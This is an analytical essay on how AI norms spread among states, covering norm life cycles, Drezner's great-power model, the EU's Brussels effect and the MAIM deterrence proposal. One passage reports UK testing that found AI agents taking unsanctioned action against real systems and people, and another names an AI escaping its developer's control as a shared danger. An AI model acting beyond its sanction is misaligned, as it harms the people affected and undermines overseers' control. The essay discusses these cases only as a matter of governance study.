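# Great-power cooperation and competition in AI, and the norms other states follow

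## Norms, followers and the leading AI powers

Governments try to steer how companies, agencies and armies build and use artificial intelligence (AI), through their own laws and through agreements and understandings with one another. International efforts have grown fast but unevenly. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a United Nations advisory body that described hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, and adds that only a few states participate continuously in the most important forums. The United States and China, whose developers build the strongest AI models, have the most influence on these efforts. When the two cooperate or compete over AI, other governments may adopt common norms, split into camps or go their own way, depending on how norms spread between states. Political scientists learned most of what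 they know about how norms spread by studying older subjects, such as land mines and votes for women.

### What a norm is

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition of a norm: a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". For states, a norm is a shared expectation about how they ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. Norms are visible because a state that breaks one meets disapproval, so its government explains itself. In the 1990s the United States kept giving reasons why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that Washington recognised an emerging norm against mines. They also distinguish the existence of a norm from what states do, so that it is possible to ask whether the norm changed their behaviour. In AI, one example is the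 expectation that a human being, and never an AI system, should decide to use nuclear weapons, on which the United States and China reached an understanding in 2024.

A law binds those under it and usually carries penalties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A law can exist without a norm that other states share. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU. They found that none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

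A technical standard specifies how to do something, not whether anyone should. The C2PA specification, which an industry coalition maintains, describes how to attach a record of an image's origin to the image. The view that governments should make companies label AI-made images would be a norm, and the specification is one way of meeting it. Standards and norms can overlap, though. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) counts the protocols of non-state bodies as "small n" norms, alongside the "big N" norms that governments promote, because a protocol can build some states' values and interests into what everyone does.

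Habits, unlike norms, carry no obligation. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of its Kimi models so that anyone can download and run them. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). If Moonshot did not publish the weights of its next model, some users would complain, but it would not be breaking any rule that governments hold one another to.

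### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a "life cycle" in three stages, each with its own actors and motives. A norm emerges when people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross. Through it, he helped bring about the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and, eventually, governments willing to take up their cause.

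If enough states adopt a norm, a cascade follows. Other governments then adopt it faster, even where nobody at home is asking for it. The states already committed praise those that join and censure those that hold out, sometimes adding sanctions or material rewards. Governments conform because they want to look legitimate at home and abroad, because they want to belong, and because their leaders like to be well thought of. Many norms never reach the final stage, internalisation, when states conform almost automatically and debate has ended. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example.

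A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink say it rarely reaches before about a third of states have adopted it. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, to adopt women's suffrage, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and by the authors' count 124 had taken up the treaty by that December. A third of the UN's 193 members today would be about 65, but that number is not a reliable threshold. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis from a handful of cases, and they say no one has a theory of why norms tip or a way of predicting when.

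A norm's spread also depends on which states adopt it. "Critical states" are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain were, because they produced mines. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The critical states need not be unanimous, since the United States refused the mine treaty and the norm spread anyway. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, provided that campaign groups and a core of committed states are pushing for it. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions both spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

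Which states are critical to an AI norm depends on the norm. A limit on training the most capable models would have little effect without the United States and China, because their companies train most of them. A norm against mass surveillance with AI would need the support of every government that buys the cameras and software, and many governments do.

### Four levels of following

Extending the vote or giving up mines is a definite act. Much of what governments have adopted on AI is softer, and a count of adopters can mislead unless it separates four levels of following, from weak to strong:

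1. Signing a declaration. This costs little at the time, and a vague enough text will suit governments that disagree.
2. Voting for a resolution, usually in the UN General Assembly. The text still binds nobody, but a recorded vote puts the choice in public view, including a choice to vote against a powerful friend.
3. Changing domestic law or procurement, that is, what the state itself buys. Officials and companies now have to act differently, and a later government must take trouble to undo it.
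4. Changing conduct when it is costly, for example by giving up a weapon, a supplier or a means of surveillance that the government would otherwise have used.

Schwab and colleagues examined how twenty jurisdictions address four areas of policy on general-purpose AI: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Almost every body responsible for evaluating models lacked the power to act on its findings.

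A state can also endorse a norm and do the opposite. In November 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a text on the ethics of AI which recommends that governments not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The text is voluntary and did not oblige members to end existing surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the membership included countries known to practise such surveillance. China joined the consensus, although its authorities had by then built a dense system of AI-aided surveillance over the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

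Sweijs and Romansky call it "norm signalling" when a government endorses a norm and gains reputation, or a seat in the discussion, without changing its behaviour. Other governments interpret a norm broadly enough to cover what they were already doing. Endorsements that don't change behaviour still let critics point to the gap between a government's words and its actions, and Finnemore and Sikkink cite human rights research in which some leaders made real policy changes to repair their image.

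### Would the state have acted anyway?

Even when a state changes its conduct against its own interests, that does not show that it followed anyone. Following means adopting a norm because the leading powers adopted it, so the test is what the state would have done if the leading powers had acted differently. Nobody can observe this directly, but some evidence helps. The order in which states adopted a norm can rule out following. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first states to give women the vote, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain, so they cannot have been copying the great powers of the day. The evidence is more informative still when a leading power drops a norm. If its supposed followers drop it too, they were probably following. If they keep it, they either had their own reasons from the start or have acquired some since.

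A norm that many states share has three rival explanations: a common problem, pressure from others, and coincidence.

Governments that face the same problem can independently arrive at the same response. Schwab and colleagues give the example of models that can generate sexual images of children. The developer's choices determine whether a model can do this, but the images can appear wherever the model is used, and any government has strong reason to forbid them regardless of what the United States or China does.

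Outside pressure on a state to adopt a norm can take the form of threats, offers of market access, praise or an appeal to its wish to belong. Sweijs and Romansky note that powerful states have more opportunities to persuade, and that other governments may copy a powerful state after simply weighing the costs and benefits, even when it is not promoting the norm. A third state (any state other than the leading powers) counts as a follower of those powers only if it responds to their pressure or example. Neighbours, the EU and campaign groups also exert pressure. International influence contributed much to the spread of women's suffrage after 1930, but there is no clear sign that this influence came from the strongest states.

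Coincidence is easy to underrate as a reason for similar AI rules. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped held mandates older than general-purpose AI, and AI incidents mostly have to be reported through channels that governments set up for other purposes. Two countries may have similar AI rules because both already had similar rules on, say, banking or data protection. Wording can coincide too. Natorski finds that texts from the UN and the 2023 AI Safety Summit both pair great opportunities with serious risks. A government can adopt this way of talking about AI without accepting any particular duty.

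### The leading AI powers at the end of 2026

The United States and China are well ahead of other countries in building AI. Schwab and colleagues, who judge the frontier by estimates of the computing used in training, put even Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below it as of July 2026. The gap between the two leaders is small. The best closed models, which are available only through their makers' own services, are American, and the best open-weight model, one with downloadable parameters, is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the gap between closed and open-weight models in days, using an index of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before, so the gap was about three months. The best American open-weight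 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka's figure covers only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Because the gap is small, governments of other countries can download a model only a few months behind the best, and its maker cannot take it back.

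Russia is not in this race, but it matters in matters of weapons. It has a large nuclear arsenal, and its opposition weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The European Union matters because of its market and its AI Act, which created general-purpose AI as a legal category. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of a dispute over how far the Act reaches abroad. One side contrasts it with EU data protection law, which led companies to rebuild their systems and left them no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere, but give European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate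 model for each market would cost too much. If so, people outside the EU may get European safety measures that their own governments never adopted, and a count of national laws would miss this. Repeated delays in putting the Act into effect make its influence abroad harder to rely on.

### Two claims

Optimists claim that cooperation between rival leading powers produces common norms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines an explicitly hypothetical scenario in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and other states gradually join the arrangement. The declaration includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The step that needs evidence is other states joining, because two governments can keep an agreement for years without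 anyone else adopting it.

The gloomier claim is that competition produces fragmentation, with different groups of states adopting separate and incompatible norms, standards or suppliers. The American-led Pax Silica and the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) look like the beginnings of two such groups. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes AI governance as already fragmented and gives other states three apparent options: join the American alliance system, join a bloc around China, or stay out of both. But it also argues that the rivals still depend on each other, and that technically capable states between them can gain influence by vouching for what neither power can check about the other. On this account, competition creates a role for intermediaries, which can also carry norms between the two sides.

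Each claim could be wrong independently of the other. Cooperation would have achieved little if other states signed what the two powers agreed but didn't change their behaviour, or if they would have acted the same way without the agreement. Competition might not fragment norms if two groups with different members and suppliers expect much the same of a state, or if third states write common rules without waiting for either power. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that some third states want common rules. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". A government with that worry could see a bargain between Washington and Beijing as a reason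 to stay away.

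## The argument that great powers set the rules

The hope that a bargain between Washington and Beijing would bring other governments along rests on an older argument about power, which has four steps:

1. The leading powers control things that other states need.
2. Other states will change their policies to keep their access to those things.
3. When the leading powers agree with each other, a state that dislikes their terms has nowhere else to go.
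4. The terms they agree on therefore become the general norm.

The United States and China do control important supplies for AI. The American company Nvidia has 92 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, according to Emmie Hine's *AI's Great Power Paradox* (Australian Institute of International Affairs). China mines roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and other electronics firms need, and processes 90 percent of them. But the two countries also depend on each other's supplies. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, as part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on rare-earth exports. The two powers have less control over models than over chips, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

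Whether a state will change its policy in exchange for access depends on what it has to give up. A government may sign a declaration to protect its chip supply and still refuse to give up a surveillance system it relies on. The argument is therefore more useful for predicting whether states will sign declarations than whether they will make difficult changes to their conduct.

While the great powers compete, a government that one of them refuses can apply to the other, and can bargain by threatening to do so. If the powers agree to attach the same condition, it loses that leverage, as many states found when Washington and Moscow jointly backed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A third large market could still offer different terms, or an unhappy government could take the matter to another organisation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial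 Intelligence* (2024) expected AI to have many overlapping institutions, and warned that dissatisfied states would then choose whichever forum suited them or set up bodies that undermine the existing ones.

The step from compliance to a norm is the weakest of the four. A government that follows a rule only because it needs chips has no reason to keep following it after finding another supplier. The rule becomes a norm only if officials there come to believe that states ought to follow it, and bargaining power alone does not explain why they would.

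### Four routes by which policies spread

Governments copy one another for many reasons, some of which have little to do with power. In their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguished four ways policies spread: coercion, economic competition, learning, and imitation (which they call emulation). Their null hypothesis, the assumption a researcher has to disprove, is that each government decided independently.

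A powerful state coerces a weaker one when it changes the costs and benefits that the weaker government faces, through threats, conditions on loans or a monopoly on information. Export controls on chipmaking equipment are an example from AI. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading toolmakers, to do the same. Both announced controls in 2023. Coercion can also happen without a threat. Once the United States and Canada had agreed on free trade, Mexico stood to lose more by staying out, whether or not anyone meant to pressure it. Simmons and colleagues argue that, to establish coercion, a researcher should identify who applied the pressure, show that they favoured the policy, and trace the channel through which they worked. The states that depend most on whoever applied the pressure should also be the most likely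 to adopt the policy. But a government may want the pressure. One study they cite argues that governments often take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outsider to impose the conditions.

Economic competition works between equals. When a country relaxes its rules, others that sell the same goods or seek the same investors fear losing business and relax theirs. The European debate over the AI Act follows this pattern. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, described European leaders calling for a pause while President Trump's administration was instructing agencies to avoid rules that might impede innovation. The European leaders had reason to worry about falling behind. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* counted 40 large foundation models produced by American companies in a single year, 15 by Chinese companies and three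 by EU companies.

The studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce found strong evidence that policies spread through competition. Developing countries were much more likely to sign a treaty protecting foreign investors once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed one. When the United States changed its corporate tax system in 1986, countries with similarly organised economies followed most closely. If AI policy spreads like this, the American example will influence countries that compete with the United States for AI investment much more than it influences others.

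A government learns when new evidence from abroad changes its beliefs about what works, so a policy's visible success in one country should make others more likely to adopt it. The lesson may be wrong. Rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s gave much weight to evidence that cuts helped the economy and little to evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. In AI, the evidence could come from testing. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A government that tightened its own testing rules because of those results would be learning from Britain, even if Britain had not asked it to change them.

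In imitation, a government adopts a policy because states it admires or considers peers have adopted it, whether or not there is evidence that the policy works. Peru is a likely example in AI. In an article on how few countries have copied the AI Act, CEPA found two Peruvian AI laws that echo the European model, along with seventeen bills. It also reported analysts' warnings that Peru lacks the oversight to make them work. Labour treaties show the same pattern on a larger scale. In research that Simmons and colleagues cite, many countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification increased welfare spending only in the developed ones.

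The way a policy spreads affects how long it lasts after the leading power loses interest in it. A government that adopted the policy under coercion can drop it when the pressure stops, and one that adopted it to compete will watch what its rivals do next. A government that learned from another state's experience has reason to keep the policy for as long as the evidence holds, even if that state changes course.

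Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, argue that a dominant state, or hegemon, changes what elites in other nations believe, in addition to rewarding and punishing those nations. They call this socialization, in which leaders of secondary states come to embrace the ideals that the hegemon puts forward. They expect it mainly after wars and political crises, when governments are rebuilding and old elites have lost their authority. Socialization requires receptive elites, and public support alone is not enough. Coercion or material reward usually comes first, but the rewards alone cannot explain the beliefs that follow.

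They examined these ideas in American diplomacy after the two world wars and in British rule over India and Egypt. Woodrow Wilson drew enthusiastic crowds in Europe after the First World War, but the leaders he dealt with liked his programme much less. After the Second World War, American aid and occupation helped put in office people who came to share American ideas about trade and security.

An AI agreement made in peacetime would lack the upheaval that Ikenberry and Kupchan think usually makes other states open to new norms. It might still influence those states slowly, through the officials who write AI rules and the places where they train, but such influence is hard to prove. For example, Simmons and colleagues discuss the Latin American economists who studied at the University of Chicago and went home to free their countries' markets. Their governments may have sent them there because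 those governments already wanted free-market policies.

### Drezner's four outcomes

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, made the boldest version of the great-power argument in his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*. In an essay summarising the book for Cato Unbound (2007), he called a concert of great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance" of any issue that crosses borders. If he is right, global rules work only when the great powers agree on them, and no one else can stop a rule they agree on.

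Drezner defines a great power as a government that regulates a very large home market. In a review of *All Politics Is Global*, Bach (2007) notes that only the United States and the European Union then qualified, with markets of more than $10 trillion each and 41 percent of world imports between them. China's market is now large enough for it to qualify too. A large market gives its regulator power because companies must meet its rules to sell there, and would often rather meet one set of rules everywhere than keep track of several.

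Great powers do not always agree on common rules, because adopting them requires a country's firms, workers and voters to change arrangements they have built their lives and businesses around. Drezner calls this the adjustment cost. Firms that can move abroad or switch to other products resist less than those that cannot, such as farmers, who lobby their governments to keep the old rules. He therefore expected agreement to be hardest in mature, immobile industries. By that reasoning, great powers should find it easier to agree on rules for AI models now than after companies and regulators have spent ten years building around different ones.

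Drezner sorts the results by whether the great powers are in conflict with each other and whether they are in conflict with everyone else.

| | Little conflict between the great powers and other states | Much conflict between the great powers and other states |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonized standards: one set of rules, widely kept | Club standards: the powers write the rules in a small group and press others to accept them |
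| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: each power has its own rules and its own followers | Sham standards: vague global principles that nobody can enforce |

His cases illustrate the categories in the table. The technical management of the internet produced harmonized standards. The United States and the EU both gained much from coordination, gave up little, and were content to leave the work to private bodies such as ICANN, which manages internet names and addresses. Finance produced club standards. After the crises of the 1990s, the two powers wanted stricter rules, but banks in developing countries faced high costs in meeting them. The large international financial institutions preferred to decide by consensus, so the United States and the EU worked through a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum.

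Genetically modified food produced rival standards. American rules were permissive and European rules were strict, neither side persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between them. On internet content, governments disagreed too widely even to form two camps, and Drezner classed the international principles on the subject as a sham.

The hardest case for Drezner's argument concerned medicines. Campaign groups such as Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières fought for a public health exception to patent rules, and in 2001 World Trade Organization members adopted a declaration that seemed to grant it. The United States then signed bilateral trade deals with even stricter patent terms. Drezner concluded that smaller states and campaigners can block action in organisations where everyone has a voice, but that great powers will go elsewhere to get what they want.

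An agreement between the United States and China to limit the most capable AI models could fall in either of the top two boxes. If other governments wanted the same limits, the result would be harmonized standards. If they saw the limits as a way to keep them behind, a concern close to Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping, the two powers would form a club and have to press others to comply. Pax Silica and WAICO would amount to rival standards only if their members followed different rules.

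Milton Mueller, a historian of internet governance, estimated in a post for the Internet Governance Project (2007) that Drezner's model works about 75 to 80 percent of the time but fails for the internet. Drezner attributed the success of TCP/IP, the protocol by which computers on the internet exchange data, to agreement between the United States and Europe. Mueller replied that researchers and companies adopted it because it worked well and others were already using it, while European governments opposed it and the American government was divided. The EU and the United States later disagreed over who should supervise ICANN. Drezner's model predicts that the EU would then have built a rival system. It did not, and Mueller argued that this was because no government would give up the economic benefits of a single internet. Developers could likewise settle some AI standards through use, before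 governments have agreed on anything.

Others objected that the claim was too broad. Ann Florini, who studies global governance, wrote in Cato Unbound (2007) that Drezner "badly overstates his case", although she thought he made a useful point about the importance of states. Bach points out that the evidence comes from a handful of cases over twenty or thirty years, all of them still developing when Drezner wrote. The land mine treaty also fits poorly with a rule about "any" issue, since it spread without the United States, Russia or China. But the treaty concerned weapons, while Drezner's cases are about markets, where a state that refuses the rules can lose customers.

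The theory gives less reason for optimism as the number of great powers grows. Bach infers from the book that agreement will become rarer as China and India grow. In a reply in Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner wrote that more great powers would mean more new forums and more shopping around among them, though organisations competing for members might perform better. By his measure, there are at least three great powers in AI, and one of them, the EU, builds few of the leading models.

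### A game of standards

A simple game shows why rivals only sometimes settle on one standard. Suppose two powers, A and B, must each choose between A's rules for testing AI models and B's. If both use A's rules, A gets 3 and B gets 2. If both use B's, the numbers are reversed. If they choose differently, each gets *s*. In each box below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
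|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 3, 2 | *s*, *s* |
| **A uses B's standard** | *s*, *s* | 2, 3 |

Suppose *s* is only 1, because a split forces companies to test everything twice and hurts trade. Both powers then want a common standard, but each prefers its own. The power whose standard loses still gets 2, while holding out would get it only 1. It therefore gives way once it is sure that the other side will not move, and a common standard results.

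That disagreement can hurt both powers. If they choose at the same moment and neither can predict the other, then in the balanced solution each insists on its own standard two times in three. Their standards then fail to match in five cases out of nine, and each power gets an average payoff of about 1.67. Either would do better by conceding at once, for a payoff of 2.

Now let *s* be 2.5. Separate standards suit both powers better than before, perhaps because each power's companies sell mostly at home. A power that adopts the other's standard still gets only 2, so it prefers to keep its own. Each power does better with its own standard whatever the other does, so the split is stable.

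The loser prefers a split when *s* is above 2, its payoff from a common standard. Between 2 and 2.5, the winner could still secure agreement by paying the loser. At *s* = 2.2, a common standard gives the winner 0.8 more than a split and the loser 0.2 less, so a payment of 0.3 would leave both better off. At 2.5, the winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so no payment could leave both better off.

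Stephen Krasner argued in his 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* that in most conflicts over communications, states do better by agreeing but disagree over which agreement to have. Which agreement they reach then depends on power, because powerful states can influence who takes part, who moves first, and what the other side stands to gain or lose. In the game with *s* = 1, suppose A passes a law, its companies build their products around it, and nobody expects A to reverse it. B can then choose between 2 and 1, so it takes 2, and A gets the extra point without having to threaten anyone.

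If adopting separate standards would hurt the two great powers badly, other governments will probably face a single standard that they had no part in writing. If it would hurt them little, other governments will have two standards to choose from, and the kind of power Krasner describes will affect which one they can adopt.

### The European Union as a test

European policymakers did not think the EU had to be a leading AI power to set rules for AI. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, they meant the AI Act to serve as a blueprint for global AI governance, and relied on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect".

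In the effect's *de facto* form, companies apply European rules to their products worldwide, although other countries do not require it. In its *de jure* form, other governments write similar rules into their own law. *De facto* influence can lead to *de jure* influence. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that want to sell in Europe will have to meet its AI rules, and will then probably lobby their own government to impose the same rules on local competitors. Guatemala would then be following a market power that is not one of the two leaders in AI.

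Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, sets out Bradford's conditions. A regulator needs a large market, the capacity to make and enforce rules, and an inclination to set strict ones. The target has to be inelastic, meaning producers cannot easily take their business elsewhere. The product has to be non-divisible, meaning separate versions for separate markets would cost too much. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, met these conditions well. Apple and Google applied its standards across their global business, and the GDPR inspired California's privacy law of 2018 and Brazil's of 2020.

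The EU's AI Act meets some of these conditions. Europe's market is large, and the Act binds companies directly, without further legislation by the member states, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. It also covers firms outside the EU whose systems affect people inside it. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) complains that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment and make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China. The article comes from a Washington think tank that opposes much of the Act, but its complaint makes sense only if American companies cannot ignore the European market.

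The weak point is divisibility, meaning that companies may be able to comply with one market's rules without changing what they do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report a sceptical argument that only the paperwork need vary between markets, but even this argument includes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. Reducing the risks of these models may require changes to the models themselves, so European requirements could affect practice elsewhere, provided that the EU specifies them early enough.

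Evidence of a *de facto* effect is mixed. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports research finding that nearly half the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. Companies evidently take notice of the Act even where it doesn't bind them, although citing a law is much easier than obeying it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined only the privacy policies of language model providers. These still used the vocabulary of the GDPR, but only the policy of Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act. This is weak evidence against an effect, because a privacy policy is a more natural place to mention a privacy law than an AI law. Neither finding shows whether any company trained or tested a model differently.

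Few governments have imitated the EU's rules. CEPA found few examples besides Peru, though Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but Schwab and colleagues counted Brazil among the countries still legislating in mid-2026. They also describe drafts in Kenya and Nigeria as among the most demanding on AI providers in their sample, but that alone does not show that either country took its draft from the EU.

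Asian governments have borrowed selectively from the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" systems, a category that resembles the EU's "high-risk" one. But the act bans no uses outright, and its largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Vietnam's law of December 2025 also sorts AI systems by risk. Japan's law of May 2025 instead promotes AI and sets no fines for companies.

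The EU's vocabulary has spread more widely than its duties, but some jurisdictions have not adopted it. Three-quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped do not define general-purpose AI. California, home to several leading developers, wrote its own terms. Its 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>. The Californian duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", neither of which has a direct European counterpart.

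A poor fit may be one reason for the limited copying. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds European influence on AI rules in developing countries, but cites critics who say that European models can suit these countries badly because their social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ. In Crum's more cooperative explanation, experimentalist governance, regulators face a common problem and none knows which rules will work, so each watches the others and adopts what seems useful. Simmons and colleagues would call this learning, and it explains selective borrowing better than the Brussels effect does. Before the Act was adopted, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* forecast real influence abroad but only a limited Brussels effect, and that forecast has held up fairly well.

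The EU then postponed the part of the Act that would have tested its influence most directly. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to start in August 2026. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for a pause. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images of people, so the EU was still willing to make new rules. The duties on makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, stayed in place.

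The delay is evidence against the EU being an independent rule-setter, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the delay happened. Crum, writing a year earlier, said the Commission was considering a pause because of American pressure combined with similar signals from European companies and politicians. If American pressure caused the delay, that would support the view that even a very large market cannot keep strict AI rules against the wishes of a leading AI power. But European companies had their own objections and might have won a delay without American pressure. Fear of losing investment to the United States is an intermediate case, because it is a response to American policy but can arise without an American threat.

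Postponement also makes it harder for the EU to gain by moving first, because in the standards game A's early move works only if B believes that A will not reverse it.

South Korea may have taken the idea of sorting AI systems by risk from Europe, but it did not wait for Europe to apply it first. Its AI law took effect in January 2026, when the EU's high-risk duties were not yet in force and the Commission had already proposed to delay them.

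## Mutual vulnerability as a reason for rivals to cooperate

Great powers have a commercial reason to agree on rules, because separate rules cost their companies money, but they may also agree out of fear. Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when each could badly hurt the other, or the same accident or attacker could badly hurt both, and neither can prevent the harm alone. Each of the three kinds of mutual vulnerability supports a different sort of agreement.

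Rivals are mutually vulnerable when each can do the other serious harm, as the United States and Russia can with nuclear missiles. In AI, each side might be able to wreck the other's data centres. This gives them a reason to agree on limits on particular weapons or targets, a way to check that both sides keep to those limits, and a direct line for emergencies. Two governments can make such an agreement without any other state changing its policy.

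Rivals have a reason to cooperate when the same outside danger threatens both, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen. They can adopt common safety tests, share prompt warnings about incidents, and work together to keep dangerous models away from criminals. A careless developer in any country could undo these efforts, so the two powers also have a reason to bring in other states.

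Rivals can also depend on each other's supplies, as the United States and China do for rare earths and chips. This dependence supports a trade truce, like the one that let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in 2025. A truce gives other governments no norm to adopt. It also may not outlast the dependence, because the United States is trying to build other supply chains through Pax Silica and China is developing its own chips.

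### Why nuclear rivals accepted limits

A secure second-strike force could survive a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an enemy can't find them all at once. When both sides have such a force, neither can expect to win by striking first. Extra missiles add little to either side's safety, so limiting them saves money at little risk.

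*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race to build human-level AI, sets out the attacker's calculation. Suppose that a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and that success is worth *V*. Failure brings retaliation that costs *D*, and the attack itself costs *I*. The attacker breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so it will strike only if the prize is worth more than

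*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If the chance is only 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. Hidden submarines lower π, the chance of success, so they discourage an attack even when neither side trusts the other.

A good missile defence can make war more likely, because the country that has it need not fear retaliation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences to a few sites, deliberately leaving most of their own people open to attack.

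They took a long time to reach that agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The two governments set up a direct line and banned all but underground nuclear tests in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. When American officials proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defending one's own people could hardly be wrong. Both countries were vulnerable for years before their leaders drew the same conclusion from that vulnerability, and they might not have survived those years.

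### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

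Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. It might keep control of the system and use it to dominate China, perhaps by finding a way to disable China's nuclear weapons, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. China could not count on an American promise to use the system peacefully, so it would rather damage the project than wait for it to succeed. The United States would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

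Both countries have the means to act on this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, that the most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state could start by covertly sabotaging a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against assets unrelated to AI. The milder steps give the other side a warning and a chance to stop.

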